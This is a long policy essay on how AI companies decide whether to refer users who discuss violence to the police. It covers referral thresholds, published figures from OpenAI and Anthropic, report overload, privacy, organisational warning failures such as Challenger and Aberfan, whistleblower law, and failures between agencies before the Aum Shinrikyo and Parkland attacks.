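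Each step should be judged by what it adds to the steps already taken. If a parent's intervention would prevent one attack in ten and a referral would raise that to two in ten, the referral prevents only one more in ten, so the threshold for making it doubles to about 1 per cent.

### Stated plans and structured judgement

One way to decide whether a user has passed a threshold is to require that the user has stated whom they want to attack, with what and when. Two reviewers are likely to reach the same answer under this rule, an outsider can check their work, and the rule is unlikely to lead to action against users who are merely angry.

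The rule misses many attackers because they never supply all three elements: a target, a weapon and a date. The *Safe School Initiative* (2004), a study by the US Secret Service and Department of Education, examined 37 attacks on American schools. Only 17 per cent of the attackers had directly threatened their target beforehand, though in 81 per cent of the attacks at least one other person knew that the attacker was considering or planning it. Threat-assessment professionals, the psychologists and police officers who specialise in preventing targeted violence, therefore distinguish between making a threat and posing one. The rule can also raise false alarms, because a detailed role-play contains all three elements.

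Professionals who assess the risk of violence mostly use structured judgement. An assessor works through a fixed list of factors that research has linked to violence, notes which are present, and considers how they fit together in the person's life before making an overall judgement, without adding up points. The forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy developed one such list, the TRAP-18, for terrorists who act alone. Eight of its 18 items are recent warning behaviours, such as research and preparation for an attack, fixation on a person or cause, and telling a third party about the plan. The other ten are longer-lasting characteristics, such as a personal grievance. One recent warning behaviour can be enough to justify actively managing the case, while longer-lasting characteristics alone justify monitoring.

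Such lists come largely from studies of people who did attack. They describe attackers well but are much less informative about what share of harmless people fit the same description, which is also needed to calculate a likelihood ratio.

AI companies have trouble assessing threats. Health professionals who do this work consider psychiatric and criminal history and access to weapons, but CIGI's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* points out that AI companies lack almost all of this information. Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the police knew about the attacker's mental-health crises and the guns in the home, while OpenAI had only the chats.

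But the police had evidence of means, and OpenAI had evidence of intent. If the recipient can check a name against its own records in a few minutes, the company doesn't need to settle the question alone. A quiet check of police records also has a much lower c than a visit. In Mother Jones' *The chilling role of ChatGPT in mass shootings and other violence* (2026), several leaders of the profession said that high-risk cases involving chatbots are increasing, although they described confidential investigations and gave no counts.

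### OpenAI's looser criteria and its 200 referrals

OpenAI has moved from the first approach towards the second. Its current process begins with automated flags. The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026) describes an internal channel called AutoInvestigator, which alerts staff when a user's activity seems to be becoming more frightening. OpenAI created it in 2025 after a man who had consulted ChatGPT blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas. Once a case is flagged, the reviewers, investigators and outside experts described earlier take over.

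OpenAI still requires an imminent and credible risk of harm to others before it refers an account, but it can now make a referral even if the user never states the target, means and timing of an attack. Ann O'Leary, its vice-president of global policy, said in a letter after the Tumbler Ridge shooting that the company made this change "several months ago" on the advice of mental-health, behavioural and policing experts, Global News reported. OpenAI says it would have referred the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account under its present rules, Mint reports, but outsiders cannot check this without seeing the chats and the criteria.

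More than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 is a rate of over 800 a year, at least 27 times the mid-2025 rate of 15 to 30 a year. A lower threshold would explain the increase, but so would better detection or more users with violent plans. Rijo notes that OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter, gave no breakdown by country or agency, and didn't report how many referrals concerned a named person, how many led to an arrest or how many users they were drawn from.

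OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and links to two news stories. One is about a farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies matter because they could show whether he proposed the violence or was answering a chatbot that had kept the subject going. Given his release date, he was arrested on about 20 June, so OpenAI must have made this referral before the quarter that the figure covers.

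Judging OpenAI's referral threshold would require knowing what happened to the users it reviewed and decided not to refer, in addition to a full count of arrests. At a threshold of 0.5 per cent, 199 of 200 referrals could concern harmless people without the company having made a mistake. If nearly all referrals led to charges, the threshold might well be too high.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027 covering the second half of 2026, with new editions every six months. It has said the report will contain relevant data but hasn't committed to including any of these figures.

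### What other companies say they will do

Anthropic's published wording is broader than OpenAI's. Its privacy policy lets the company disclose data to the police when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent "serious harm to any person or to property", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office*. The harm need not be imminent, or even physical. When a government asks for data, Anthropic requires a valid legal order except in emergencies that may result in imminent physical harm or death.

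Meta and Google reserve similar discretion. Meta's privacy policy permits sharing to prevent death or imminent bodily harm, according to the comparison in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*. Google says it may give information to a government agency if it reasonably believes this can prevent a death or serious physical harm, and its examples include bomb threats and school shootings. These clauses allow a company to share information but don't commit it to referring anyone, and they reveal little about how much evidence its staff require in practice.

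Tom's Hardware describes three cases from the late summer and autumn of 2026 in which conversations with Claude reached the police. A 22-year-old man in San Antonio was charged over messages about shooting at a nearby elementary school. A Florida woman was charged after writing that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office and allegedly mentioning a new gun the next day. A man in San Francisco threatened Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle. The police neither arrested nor charged him, and he said he had been joking.

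A fourth case followed in South Korea. On 24 November, a man threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic told the FBI, and Korean police searched his flat on 2 December with a tactical unit on standby. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI*, they found no explosives, and he too said he had been joking.

Two of these four threats were against Anthropic or its chief executive. These threats were explicit, and anyone who receives a threat may call the police. Still, a company weighs H differently when its own staff are the possible victims, and it would be useful to know whether strangers get the same protection. Anthropic's statistics don't show this, because they cover requests from governments and omit the referrals it makes on its own initiative.

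Clubic's *Anthropic surveille-t-elle les militants anti-IA avec un système de « précrime » ?* reports that in the San Francisco case, the referral came five days after the message, and an Anthropic employee refused to show the police the full messages, citing company policy. This is a rather odd way to protect the user's privacy, because the police learn that a named man may be dangerous but lack the context that could clear him.

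### When reports flood the recipient

We have so far considered each referral separately. But the police have a limited number of officers, so time spent on one report leaves less for the others.

Suppose they can visit 100 people. In the earlier example with three signals, the company can report only the users who showed all three, or lower its threshold and report everyone who showed the first two.

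| What the company sends | Reports | Planners among them | Planners visited | Harmless people visited | Attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users with all three signals | 24 | 11.3 | 11.3 | 12.5 | 2.3 |
| Users with the first two, in no order | 2,523 | 22.5 | 0.9 | 99.1 | 0.2 |
| The same users, strongest cases first | 2,523 | 22.5 | 11.6 | 88.4 | 2.3 |

Lowering the threshold doubles the number of people planning attacks who appear in the reports, but prevents less than a tenth as many attacks because the police can no longer find them. Ranking the reports fixes most of this problem. Even with ranking, the police make 76 extra visits to harmless people and find, on average, a third of an additional planner.

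*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Előd Takáts, 2011) studies this problem in banking. Banks must report transactions that look like money laundering, and face fines if they miss some. In Takáts's model, a bank monitors its customers and decides which transactions to report, and a government agency uses the reports to choose what to investigate. The bank knows more about each transaction than it can put into a report. With no fine, it has little reason to look for laundering. As the fine rises, it reports more, including transactions that it thinks are probably innocent. If the fine is high enough, the bank reports everything, and the agency learns no more than if it had reported nothing. Takáts proposes lower fines and a fee for each report, so that the bank bears some of the cost of a false alarm.

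American banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), a survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, found that a median of 4 per cent of reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement, among banks that kept records. The banks would like to file fewer reports, so they have an interest in a low figure. The figure also understates the reports' use, because investigators search the database years later, once they have a suspect, and an old report may then help to convict someone. A warning of a shooting, however, has to be read in time to prevent it.

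The closest precedent for AI companies is the CyberTipline, the American clearing house for reports of online child sexual exploitation. US companies must report apparent abuse material they find, and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which runs the CyberTipline, passes the reports to the police. The center received more than 36 million reports in 2023. Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford interviewed 66 people in companies, the center, police forces and elsewhere for *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024).

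The officers interviewed were overwhelmed and struggled most to choose which reports to investigate. Two reports could look identical, and only an investigation would show that one led to a child who was still being abused. Better reports would have helped more than additional ones, because many lacked basic information about the suspect, and companies often failed to indicate when people were sharing an image as a joke or in outrage. Officers might also need a warrant to open a file if nobody at the company had looked at it.

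Developments since then have been mixed. The REPORT Act, a US law of May 2024, made companies keep reported material for a year instead of 90 days, which gives investigators more time. It also raised the fines for failing to report, which by Takáts's reasoning should produce more weak reports. The total number of reports fell to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because the center let companies bundle reports about the same viral image. In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that Amazon had sent hundreds of thousands of reports about material it found while scanning data for training AI. Amazon said it had deliberately set its scanner to flag too much, and the center said the reports were unusable because they did not show where the material came from.

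OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, according to its *Trust & transparency*. At that rate, it makes as many CyberTipline reports in seven hours as it made violence referrals in the whole third quarter. Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content in the second half of 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* also promised support for the child-safety investigators who receive such reports.

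Reports of planned violence would probably be harder to handle than these. An officer can look at an image and see that it is illegal, and software can match it to a known file. A conversation about killing someone may be fiction, and even when it isn't fiction, it is often legal. There are also a vast number of worrying conversations. OpenAI's figures from 2025, as reported by Platformer, imply that 560,000 users a week show signs of psychosis or mania. Very few of them are dangerous to anyone, but a nervous company could find something to report about many of them.

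CIGI warns that a legal duty to report threats would push companies to report too much. Emily Laidlaw, a cybersecurity law specialist at the University of Calgary, told the Canadian Press that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable" (Lethbridge Herald, 2026).

This is a strong argument against a low threshold backed by heavy penalties, but a weak one against what OpenAI has done so far. The United States alone has about 18,000 police agencies, and 200 reports a quarter worldwide will not overwhelm them. OpenAI could send several times as many before flooding the police became the main worry, if a person had reviewed each report and it gave the reasons for concern. The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge are worth watching because a large award would have the same effect as one of Takáts's fines.

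### Privacy and over-reaction

The cost c in the rule falls on one harmless person, but referrals also affect people who are never reported. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, worries that a lower, mandatory standard would harm everyone's privacy. Almost everything people write now passes through some company's servers, and Geist sees no significant difference between a chatbot conversation and an email, which few people would want Google to monitor and report. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, says companies like OpenAI already hold large amounts of sensitive information and decide for themselves how to use it. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Zajko argues that forcing them to share it with the police would make this problem worse, and that the police often lack the expertise to evaluate it.

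The Canadian government was more worried about companies reporting too little. After OpenAI's leaders explained their safety procedures to ministers, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, wrote that internal review alone is not enough "when public safety is at stake". One answer to Geist's comparison with email is that a chatbot takes part in the conversation and may be helping with the plan. OpenAI also scans conversations already, so the first loss of privacy happens when its software and staff read the messages, before the company considers a referral.

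That answer works for companies that already monitor, but a duty to report could force the others to start. The civil-liberties lawyer Jenin Younes calls this "probably a bridge too far" in Grenada Chronicle's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), a reprint from Al Jazeera, while accepting that AI gives people new access to information that could help them commit mass killings. NYU Center on Tech Policy's *Between 998 and 911* tries to meet both concerns. It proposes that companies publish and follow a policy on escalating violent content, with no general duty to monitor. People would review each case and send the police only credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence. Companies would choose how to respond to less clear content, and could direct users in crisis to 988, the American crisis line. Requiring threats to be specific would bring back some of the trouble with requiring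 a stated plan.

Another objection is that focusing on reporting neglects how companies design their chatbots. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a brief to the Canadian government from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, raises this concern and cautions that putting reporting first also creates privacy and constitutional problems. It calls for risk assessments, published safety plans and an independent regulator. Regulating design has much to recommend it, because a chatbot that refuses to help plan a shooting protects people without informing on anyone. But a refusal doesn't stop someone who already has a gun and a plan, and the company will still know about that person, so reporting is needed too.

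Monitoring can also produce a chilling effect, in which people stop saying or reading lawful things because someone may be watching. Jonathon Penney found in *Chilling Effects* (2016) that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell sharply after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance in 2013. People may be even more guarded with a chatbot that has their name. Political critics of AI have a particular reason to be cautious, since Clubic reports that an Anthropic job advertisement asked for someone able to identify threats from activism as well as terrorism and industrial espionage.

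Discouraging people from speaking freely can lead to deaths as well as restrict freedom. If someone with violent thoughts stops confiding in a chatbot, it can't suggest that they seek help, and no one gets a warning. *Doing Their Duty* (2014), by the economist Griffin Edwards, found that American state laws requiring therapists to warn of dangerous patients were associated with a rise of about 5 per cent in homicides, perhaps because patients spoke less freely or therapists avoided the riskiest ones. This is a single study, states with such laws may differ in other ways, and a chatbot is not a therapist. But a count of successful referrals would not reveal this effect, so people should hesitate before assuming that a lower threshold must save lives.

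Christoph Meyer, a political scientist at King's College London, argues in *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats* (2016) that over-reacting to a threat can harm citizens as much as under-reacting, though scholars mostly study under-reaction. He judges a response by whether it was proportionate, timely and based on a correct assessment of the threat. He suggests that both errors are more likely when institutions learn the wrong lesson from an earlier incident, when they divide decisions among units that each watch for one kind of threat, or when decision-makers already want a particular outcome.

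AI companies are exposed to at least the first two. Everyone has Tumbler Ridge in mind, and Zajko warns that policies written after a horrific crime may fail to prevent the next one while creating new harms. A team whose only job is to find violence will also tend to notice the cases it missed more than the families it frightened. OpenAI could correct for this by asking the police what they found after each of its 200 referrals and recording the harmless cases as carefully as the arrests. Those records would also give its reviewers the better likelihood ratios they need.

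## Why warnings stall inside an organisation

A referral threshold only helps if a case reaches someone with the authority to apply it. Many warnings never reach that person, or seem too minor to matter when they do. Outsiders know little about how this happens in AI companies beyond what the press has reported, such as the staff debates at OpenAI. Most of the research concerns mining, railways, spaceflight and hospitals, often because people died and a public inquiry made the records public.

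### Signals that contradict accepted beliefs

In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), the British sociologist Barry Turner compared public inquiries into three disasters. He called the years before a disaster an incubation period, in which events that conflict with accepted beliefs about danger accumulate and nobody connects them. In all three cases, institutions held rigid beliefs, a "decoy" problem distracted people from the real one, and officials neglected complaints from outsiders.

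One of his cases was Aberfan in Wales, where a heap of mining waste slid onto a school in 1966 and killed 144 people, most of them children. Three years earlier, a local council engineer had written to the National Coal Board about the danger from waste tipped behind the school. The board had no policy on the stability of its tips, because people in the industry thought of mining accidents as happening underground.

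Focusing on some serious dangers can lead a safety team to overlook others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the documents in which 12 AI companies explain how they manage catastrophic risks. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because the frameworks concentrate on listed categories such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A safety team organised around those categories could easily treat an angry teenager with a rifle as another team's responsibility.

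Turner studied only organisations that had suffered a disaster. Others may accumulate similar ignored signals for decades without one, so an incubation period is much easier to recognise afterwards than at the time.

### How NASA came to accept the danger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of its booster rockets. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was eroding these seals, although the design did not allow for any erosion.

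The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls what happened in those years the normalisation of deviance. According to her chapter in NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), erosion first appeared on the second shuttle flight. Engineers inspected the damage, calculated that the seal could tolerate more, and accepted it. That decision became the precedent for the next one. The shuttle kept coming back, and officials eventually downgraded the problem in their risk classification.

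Vaughan describes three kinds of signals that misled the engineers. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, so the engineers thought they had fixed the fault. Some were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Others became routine, and the engineers began to see erosion on flight after flight as proof that the machine was behaving as expected.

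All three patterns could occur in a team that reviews chatbot conversations. A user who rants about a colleague and then asks only about cooking for a month gives mixed signals. A plan that sounds too bizarre to be real is a weak signal. A reviewer who reads about imaginary murders every day will find the next one routine. This is an analogy, and testing it would require the kind of access to internal memos that Vaughan had at NASA.

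Her second finding, structural secrecy, is that the division of work can keep information from senior officials even when nobody hides it. Those officials depended on the project teams for technical information, so each problem reached them with the team's conclusion that it was acceptable. NASA's four-level pre-launch review was designed to be adversarial, but it ratified that conclusion every time. Extra layers of approval add little if each layer reads a summary written by the one below. An executive at an AI company who sees a one-line case description labelled "probable role-play" is in a similar position to the NASA officials.

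On the evening before the Challenger launch, 34 people in three locations held a teleconference about the unusually cold weather forecast for the morning. Nobody had told NASA's safety staff about it. Engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching, but they lacked the data to show how the cold would affect the seals. Engineers normally had to prove that it was safe to fly, but Vaughan writes that managers in effect asked them this time to prove that it was unsafe. The company withdrew its advice.

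The space shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry in 2003 because a piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Engineers had up to 16 days to investigate before re-entry, and some tried to get satellite pictures of the damage. Managers blocked the attempts because the engineers had not followed the proper procedure. Safety staff attended the management meetings but raised no objections. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that their silence kept them from providing the "checks and balances" that were their job.

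### Good luck and good judgement

People should be able to learn from a near miss without suffering the harm of a failure. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether they do. Participants, including students and NASA employees and contractors, rated a project manager whose decisions ended in success, failure or a near miss that avoided failure only by luck. They rated the manager who had the near miss much like the successful one, and both differently from the manager who failed.

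In further experiments, people who had heard about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who hadn't. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. So asking a decision-maker for that estimate may not reveal the complacency.

Employers may reward the luck as well. *Bold or reckless*, a set of experiments on risk-taking at work, asked people to compare an employee who had taken a risk successfully with one who had avoided it. On average, participants put the risk-taker's chance of being the one promoted at 79 per cent, where 50 per cent meant equal chances.

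How people respond to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used scenarios including hurricanes and a storm approaching an oil rig. People became complacent when they saw the near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more careful when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The reassuring interpretation is more common, according to AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*.

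An AI company has a harder problem than NASA, which could inspect the seals. The company seldom learns whether a user who didn't attack was harmless all along or came close to attacking and changed his mind. Suppose its leaders decline to refer ten worrying users and none of them attacks anyone. If each had a 1 per cent chance of attacking, the chance of this outcome was 90 per cent. If each had a 5 per cent chance, it was still 60 per cent. The outcome is only 1.5 times as likely at the lower risk, yet the leaders could easily see it as evidence of sound judgement.

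### Responsibility shared among many people

People are less likely to act when they know that others could. In an experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968), students talking over an intercom heard another participant apparently having a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who believed four others were also listening.

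If five real listeners had each had an independent 31 per cent chance of helping, the chance that at least one would help would have been 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84 per cent. By this calculation, a victim is no more likely to get help with five listeners than with one. A company may therefore be wrong to count on somebody speaking up because a dozen employees have read a conversation.

Employees can talk to one another, but each department sees only part of the problem and has authority over only that part. In *Why supply-chain warnings stall before they become decisions*, an opinion piece about British government, Shabad (2026) argues that an official who acts early on a problem that crosses departments risks blame for overstepping, while one who waits until the crisis is undeniable risks very little.

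### Who pays for a referral

The decision rule in the previous section was based on the consequences for everyone, which can be very different from the consequences for the company. A referral takes staff time and may bring accusations of spying on customers, while most of the benefit goes to potential victims who may never have used the product.

Take the earlier figures, in which an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken police visit and a visit has a one in five chance of preventing it. The right threshold was about 0.5 per cent. Now suppose that a referral costs the company as much as the visit costs a harmless person, but that the company bears only 2 per cent of the harm from an attack:

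company's threshold = 1 / (1 + 0.2 × 20) = 20 per cent

This company would demand 40 times as high a probability before acting, even if nobody in it were callous. Lawsuits and bad publicity increase its share of the harm. If that share rose to 50 per cent, the threshold would fall to about 1 per cent. A company can also act too readily, as in Takáts's model of banks, if it fears large damages in court and bears little of the harm from a false alarm.

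Once an employee has flagged a user in writing, a victim's lawyer can argue that the company knew and did nothing. This gives the company a reason to refer the cases it has flagged, but also a reason to avoid looking for more and to discuss difficult ones by phone instead of in writing. American law on child sexual abuse material creates a similar incentive not to look, because companies must report what they find but have no general duty to search. Companies will keep fewer records if courts treat a diligent company's records as proof of guilt but accept a careless company's ignorance as a defence.

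### When senior restraint is right

Executives who overrule their investigators may be right. Investigators spend their days on the most frightening conversations from a very large user base, so they can lose sight of how many people write such things and never hurt anyone. Executives can compare cases across teams and consider privacy.

The shuttle partly supports this view. Every flight produced anomalies on many parts, and NASA halted launches for faults it recognised as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct. If any worried engineer could have grounded the fleet indefinitely, it would never have flown. Also, grounding a shuttle costs money and takes time, while a referral can hurt someone who has done nothing wrong. It would therefore be wrong to copy NASA's normal rule and require reviewers to prove that a user is safe before they close a case.

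Restraint is valuable only if the senior person can tell dangerous cases from harmless ones. Suppose investigators recommend 1,000 referrals, of which 10 concern real planners. One executive approves 9 of those 10 and a fifth of the other 990, for a total of 207. Another, who just wants fewer referrals, also approves 207, but regardless of merit, so they include only about 2 of the planners. The two executives look equally cautious from outside, and perhaps from inside. To find out which kind a company has, someone has to check the cases the executive turned down.

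### Owners, deadlines and written reasons

The simplest remedy for shared responsibility is to give each case one owner until it closes. The intercom experiment supports this indirectly, since people who thought they alone could help usually did. The owner needs the power to decide or to demand a decision, because without it they would be easy to blame for outcomes they couldn't control. A single owner can also misjudge a case, so the most serious cases need a second reader who forms a view before hearing the owner's.

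A deadline prevents a case from lapsing through delay, and in the warehouse example a faster decision would have been enough to allow action before the fire. The deadline should come with a default, such as automatic escalation to the next level if nobody has decided within 48 hours. A deadline can also lead to a rushed decision, because a manager may find it quicker to write "no action" than to ask for more evidence. Extensions should be possible, but the owner should have to request them.

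Shabad proposes that when a risk has come up at two consecutive reviews without action, someone should have to document and take responsibility for the decision to keep waiting. He means this for slow government departments and has no trial to support it. For a user who may be planning violence, the reviews would have to be days or hours apart.

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed experiments in which people thought more self-critically when they knew before deciding that they would have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they did not know. If they had already committed themselves, or knew what the audience wanted to hear, they mostly looked for justifications. This suggests that the owner should write the reason before the decision is final, for a reader who has no stake in it. "Not imminent" is too short to be useful. A better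 note would give the innocent explanation that the owner finds most likely and the new fact that would reopen the case, along with the probability estimate that helps later reviewers resist hindsight.

Lawyers may well object to such notes because a court could order the company to produce them. Legislators could protect the notes, as a 2005 US law does for certain hospital safety reports, but victims' families would then lose evidence they might need. Protecting only honest reviews of past cases, and not the original decision, seems better to me than blanket protection.

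### Routes for dissent and reviews of rejected cases

An employee whose manager has closed a case needs someone else to take it to. After Challenger, the presidential commission told NASA to set up a headquarters safety office with direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but Vaughan's chapter for NASA explains why this did not prevent the loss of Columbia. Each space centre kept its own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director and was funded by the activities it was supposed to check. Later budget cuts reduced the safety staff again. A dissent route in an AI company would be similarly weak if it led to someone whose budget or promotion depended on the executive who had closed the case.

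The companies' public documents give little sign of such independence. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored 12 companies on whether they had an executive dedicated to managing risk. The median was 0 per cent. Anthropic scored 75 per cent, and the next best companies scored 25. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and it was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. A company that adopted the best governance practice found among the 12 would score 75 per cent, compared with a median of 20, so better arrangements are evidently feasible.

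These scores measure what companies have promised in writing, and actual practice may be better or worse. The frameworks also deal mainly with dangerous models, so they contain little about who decides what to do about a dangerous user. OpenAI's account of its reviewers, investigators and outside experts is more informative, but it does not cover what an investigator can do after being overruled.

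People also stop using a reporting route if nothing seems to come of it. In *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital*, a survey of 349 nurses, only 33 per cent correctly recognised a near miss, and 50.7 per cent said they rarely or never reported one. Interviews in *Understanding nurses' experiences with near‐miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals* suggest one reason. Nurses who had submitted detailed reports never heard what happened next, and came to think reporting was pointless. Telling an investigator why a referral did not go ahead takes a few minutes and may determine whether they send another warning.

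BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of NASA in which people recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency, and when leaders stressed the project's importance.

Reviewing rejected cases is the most direct check on senior judgement, but waiting to see whether any lead to attacks is a poor way to do it. If 1 in 200 rejected users is dangerous, a review of 100 cases has only a 39 per cent chance of including at least one. A company would need to review about 600 cases for a 95 per cent chance. Following up hundreds of people it had decided to leave alone would also invade their privacy.

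A blind second reading avoids both problems. Every few months, experienced reviewers would judge a mix of accepted and rejected files with the decisions removed. Frequent disagreement would show that the outcome depends on who decides the case. If the second readers consistently wanted to refer cases that executives had rejected, the company would have grounds to re-examine its threshold without waiting for someone to die. Agreement would be less conclusive, because all the readers might be making the same mistake.

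### Protection for whistleblowers

When every internal route fails, an employee can go outside the company, but at OpenAI doing so could once cost money. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing employees had to sign agreements not to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice.

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employers may not retaliate against them for reporting dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible person within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and brief their directors and officers every quarter. They must give monthly updates to anyone who uses the channel, which addresses the silence that discouraged the nurses.

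The law would probably not protect an investigator who reported that the company was ignoring a likely school shooter. It covers reports of violations of the law itself and of specific and substantial dangers from "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Those kinds include expert-level help with a biological weapon, but not ordinary advice to someone with a gun. In the European Union, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but declining to call the police about a user is not obviously a breach.

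The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, has a wider definition. As introduced, it would protect employees and contractors who report a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety from the development, deployment or use of AI. The word "use" could cover the investigator's case.

Wider protection could harm customers, because the evidence in such a case is a customer's private conversation. A sincere but mistaken employee could send armed officers to a novelist's home after better-informed colleagues had decided against contacting the police. One compromise would be to protect disclosures to an independent official who is bound by confidentiality and can examine the full file before anyone contacts the police. That official would need to be available at night and at weekends, because an investigator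 who believes an attack is hours away will not wait for an office to open.

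## Why warnings get lost between agencies

A warning that leaves one organisation still has to reach someone who will act on it. When an AI company makes a referral, police forces, schools and health services may already hold other relevant information, as police in British Columbia did before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. For the attacks by Aum Shinrikyo in Japan, at a school in Parkland, Florida, and at a dance class in Southport, England, there is enough evidence to establish when most of the signals appeared and who had them.

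### Aum Shinrikyo, 1989–95

In November 1989, members of the Japanese religious cult Aum Shinrikyo murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented families opposed to the cult, along with his wife and baby son. Police in Kanagawa Prefecture knew that someone had found an Aum badge in the family's flat in Yokohama, but they treated the family as missing.

On 27 June 1994, members of the cult released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto, in Nagano Prefecture, near the homes of judges hearing a case against it. Seven people died within days. The Nagano police focused on Yoshiyuki Kono because he kept chemicals at home. Kono, a neighbour who had raised the alarm and whose wife was in a coma from the gas, was innocent but spent months under public suspicion.

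In July 1994, villagers in Kamikuishiki, in Yamanashi Prefecture, complained of foul fumes near the Aum cult's compound. The police took soil samples, and in November the national police laboratory found sarin residue in them. The *Yomiuri Shimbun* newspaper reported this on 1 January 1995, but no raid followed. On 28 February, cult members kidnapped Kiyoshi Kariya, a notary's clerk, from a Tokyo street, which gave the Tokyo police a serious crime in their own jurisdiction. They planned to raid the cult on 22 March, but on 20 March its members released sarin on five subway trains, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands.

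The hand-off failed between the laboratory and a police force able to mount a raid. Each prefecture ran its own police force, and the National Police Agency could coordinate them but not take over their investigations. The murders fell under Nagano's police, the compound under Yamanashi's and the missing family under Kanagawa's. In 1996 parliament amended the Police Act to let a prefecture's police pursue organised crime beyond its borders, which suggests that lawmakers saw those borders as part of the problem.

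The law also made the police cautious. Aum had been a registered religious corporation since 1989, and officers feared accusations of religious persecution. Japan had no law specifically against making sarin until April 1995, a month after the Tokyo attack. The residue linked the compound to the poison but did not show who had released it in Matsumoto.

These were reasons to prepare a raid carefully, but they don't seem to justify waiting four months. The police knew that sarin had killed seven people and that someone had apparently possessed it near the cult's compound. Under the decision rule described earlier, even a modest probability of such great harm would have been enough to justify acting.

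An earlier police raid on Aum Shinrikyo would probably have prevented the Tokyo subway attack, though it might have set off a different one. The cult's leaders ordered the subway attack because they expected a raid, and they had more sarin before January, when a newspaper report alone led them to destroy most of it. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) drew on interviews with former members, some of them on death row. They judged the police pursuit of the cult lax, but found that even occasional or expected police action badly disrupted its weapons work.

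### Parkland, 2017–18

On 25 September 2017, a man in Mississippi told the FBI that someone using the name "Nikolas Cruz" had commented on his YouTube page about becoming "a professional school shooter". In *Statement of David Bowdich* (2018), the FBI's deputy director told the Senate that the bureau's Jackson office received the case. An agent and a local officer interviewed the man on 2 October and searched databases and public sources. They decided they could not identify the poster and closed the case on 11 October.

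The agents could have asked YouTube for help, but they didn't because they thought the local federal prosecutors were unlikely to agree to the request, according to the House Oversight Committee's summary of an FBI briefing.

On 5 January 2018, a close friend of the Cruz family rang the FBI's national tip line in West Virginia. She said that Cruz had bought several weapons, had threatened his mother with a rifle and wanted to kill people, and that she was worried he might shoot up a school. She had also contacted the police in Parkland. The operator found the closed Mississippi case in the FBI's records and consulted her supervisor, and they closed the new case too. Nobody sent the tip to the FBI's Miami office, which covers Parkland. Forty days after the call, Cruz killed 17 people at his former high school.

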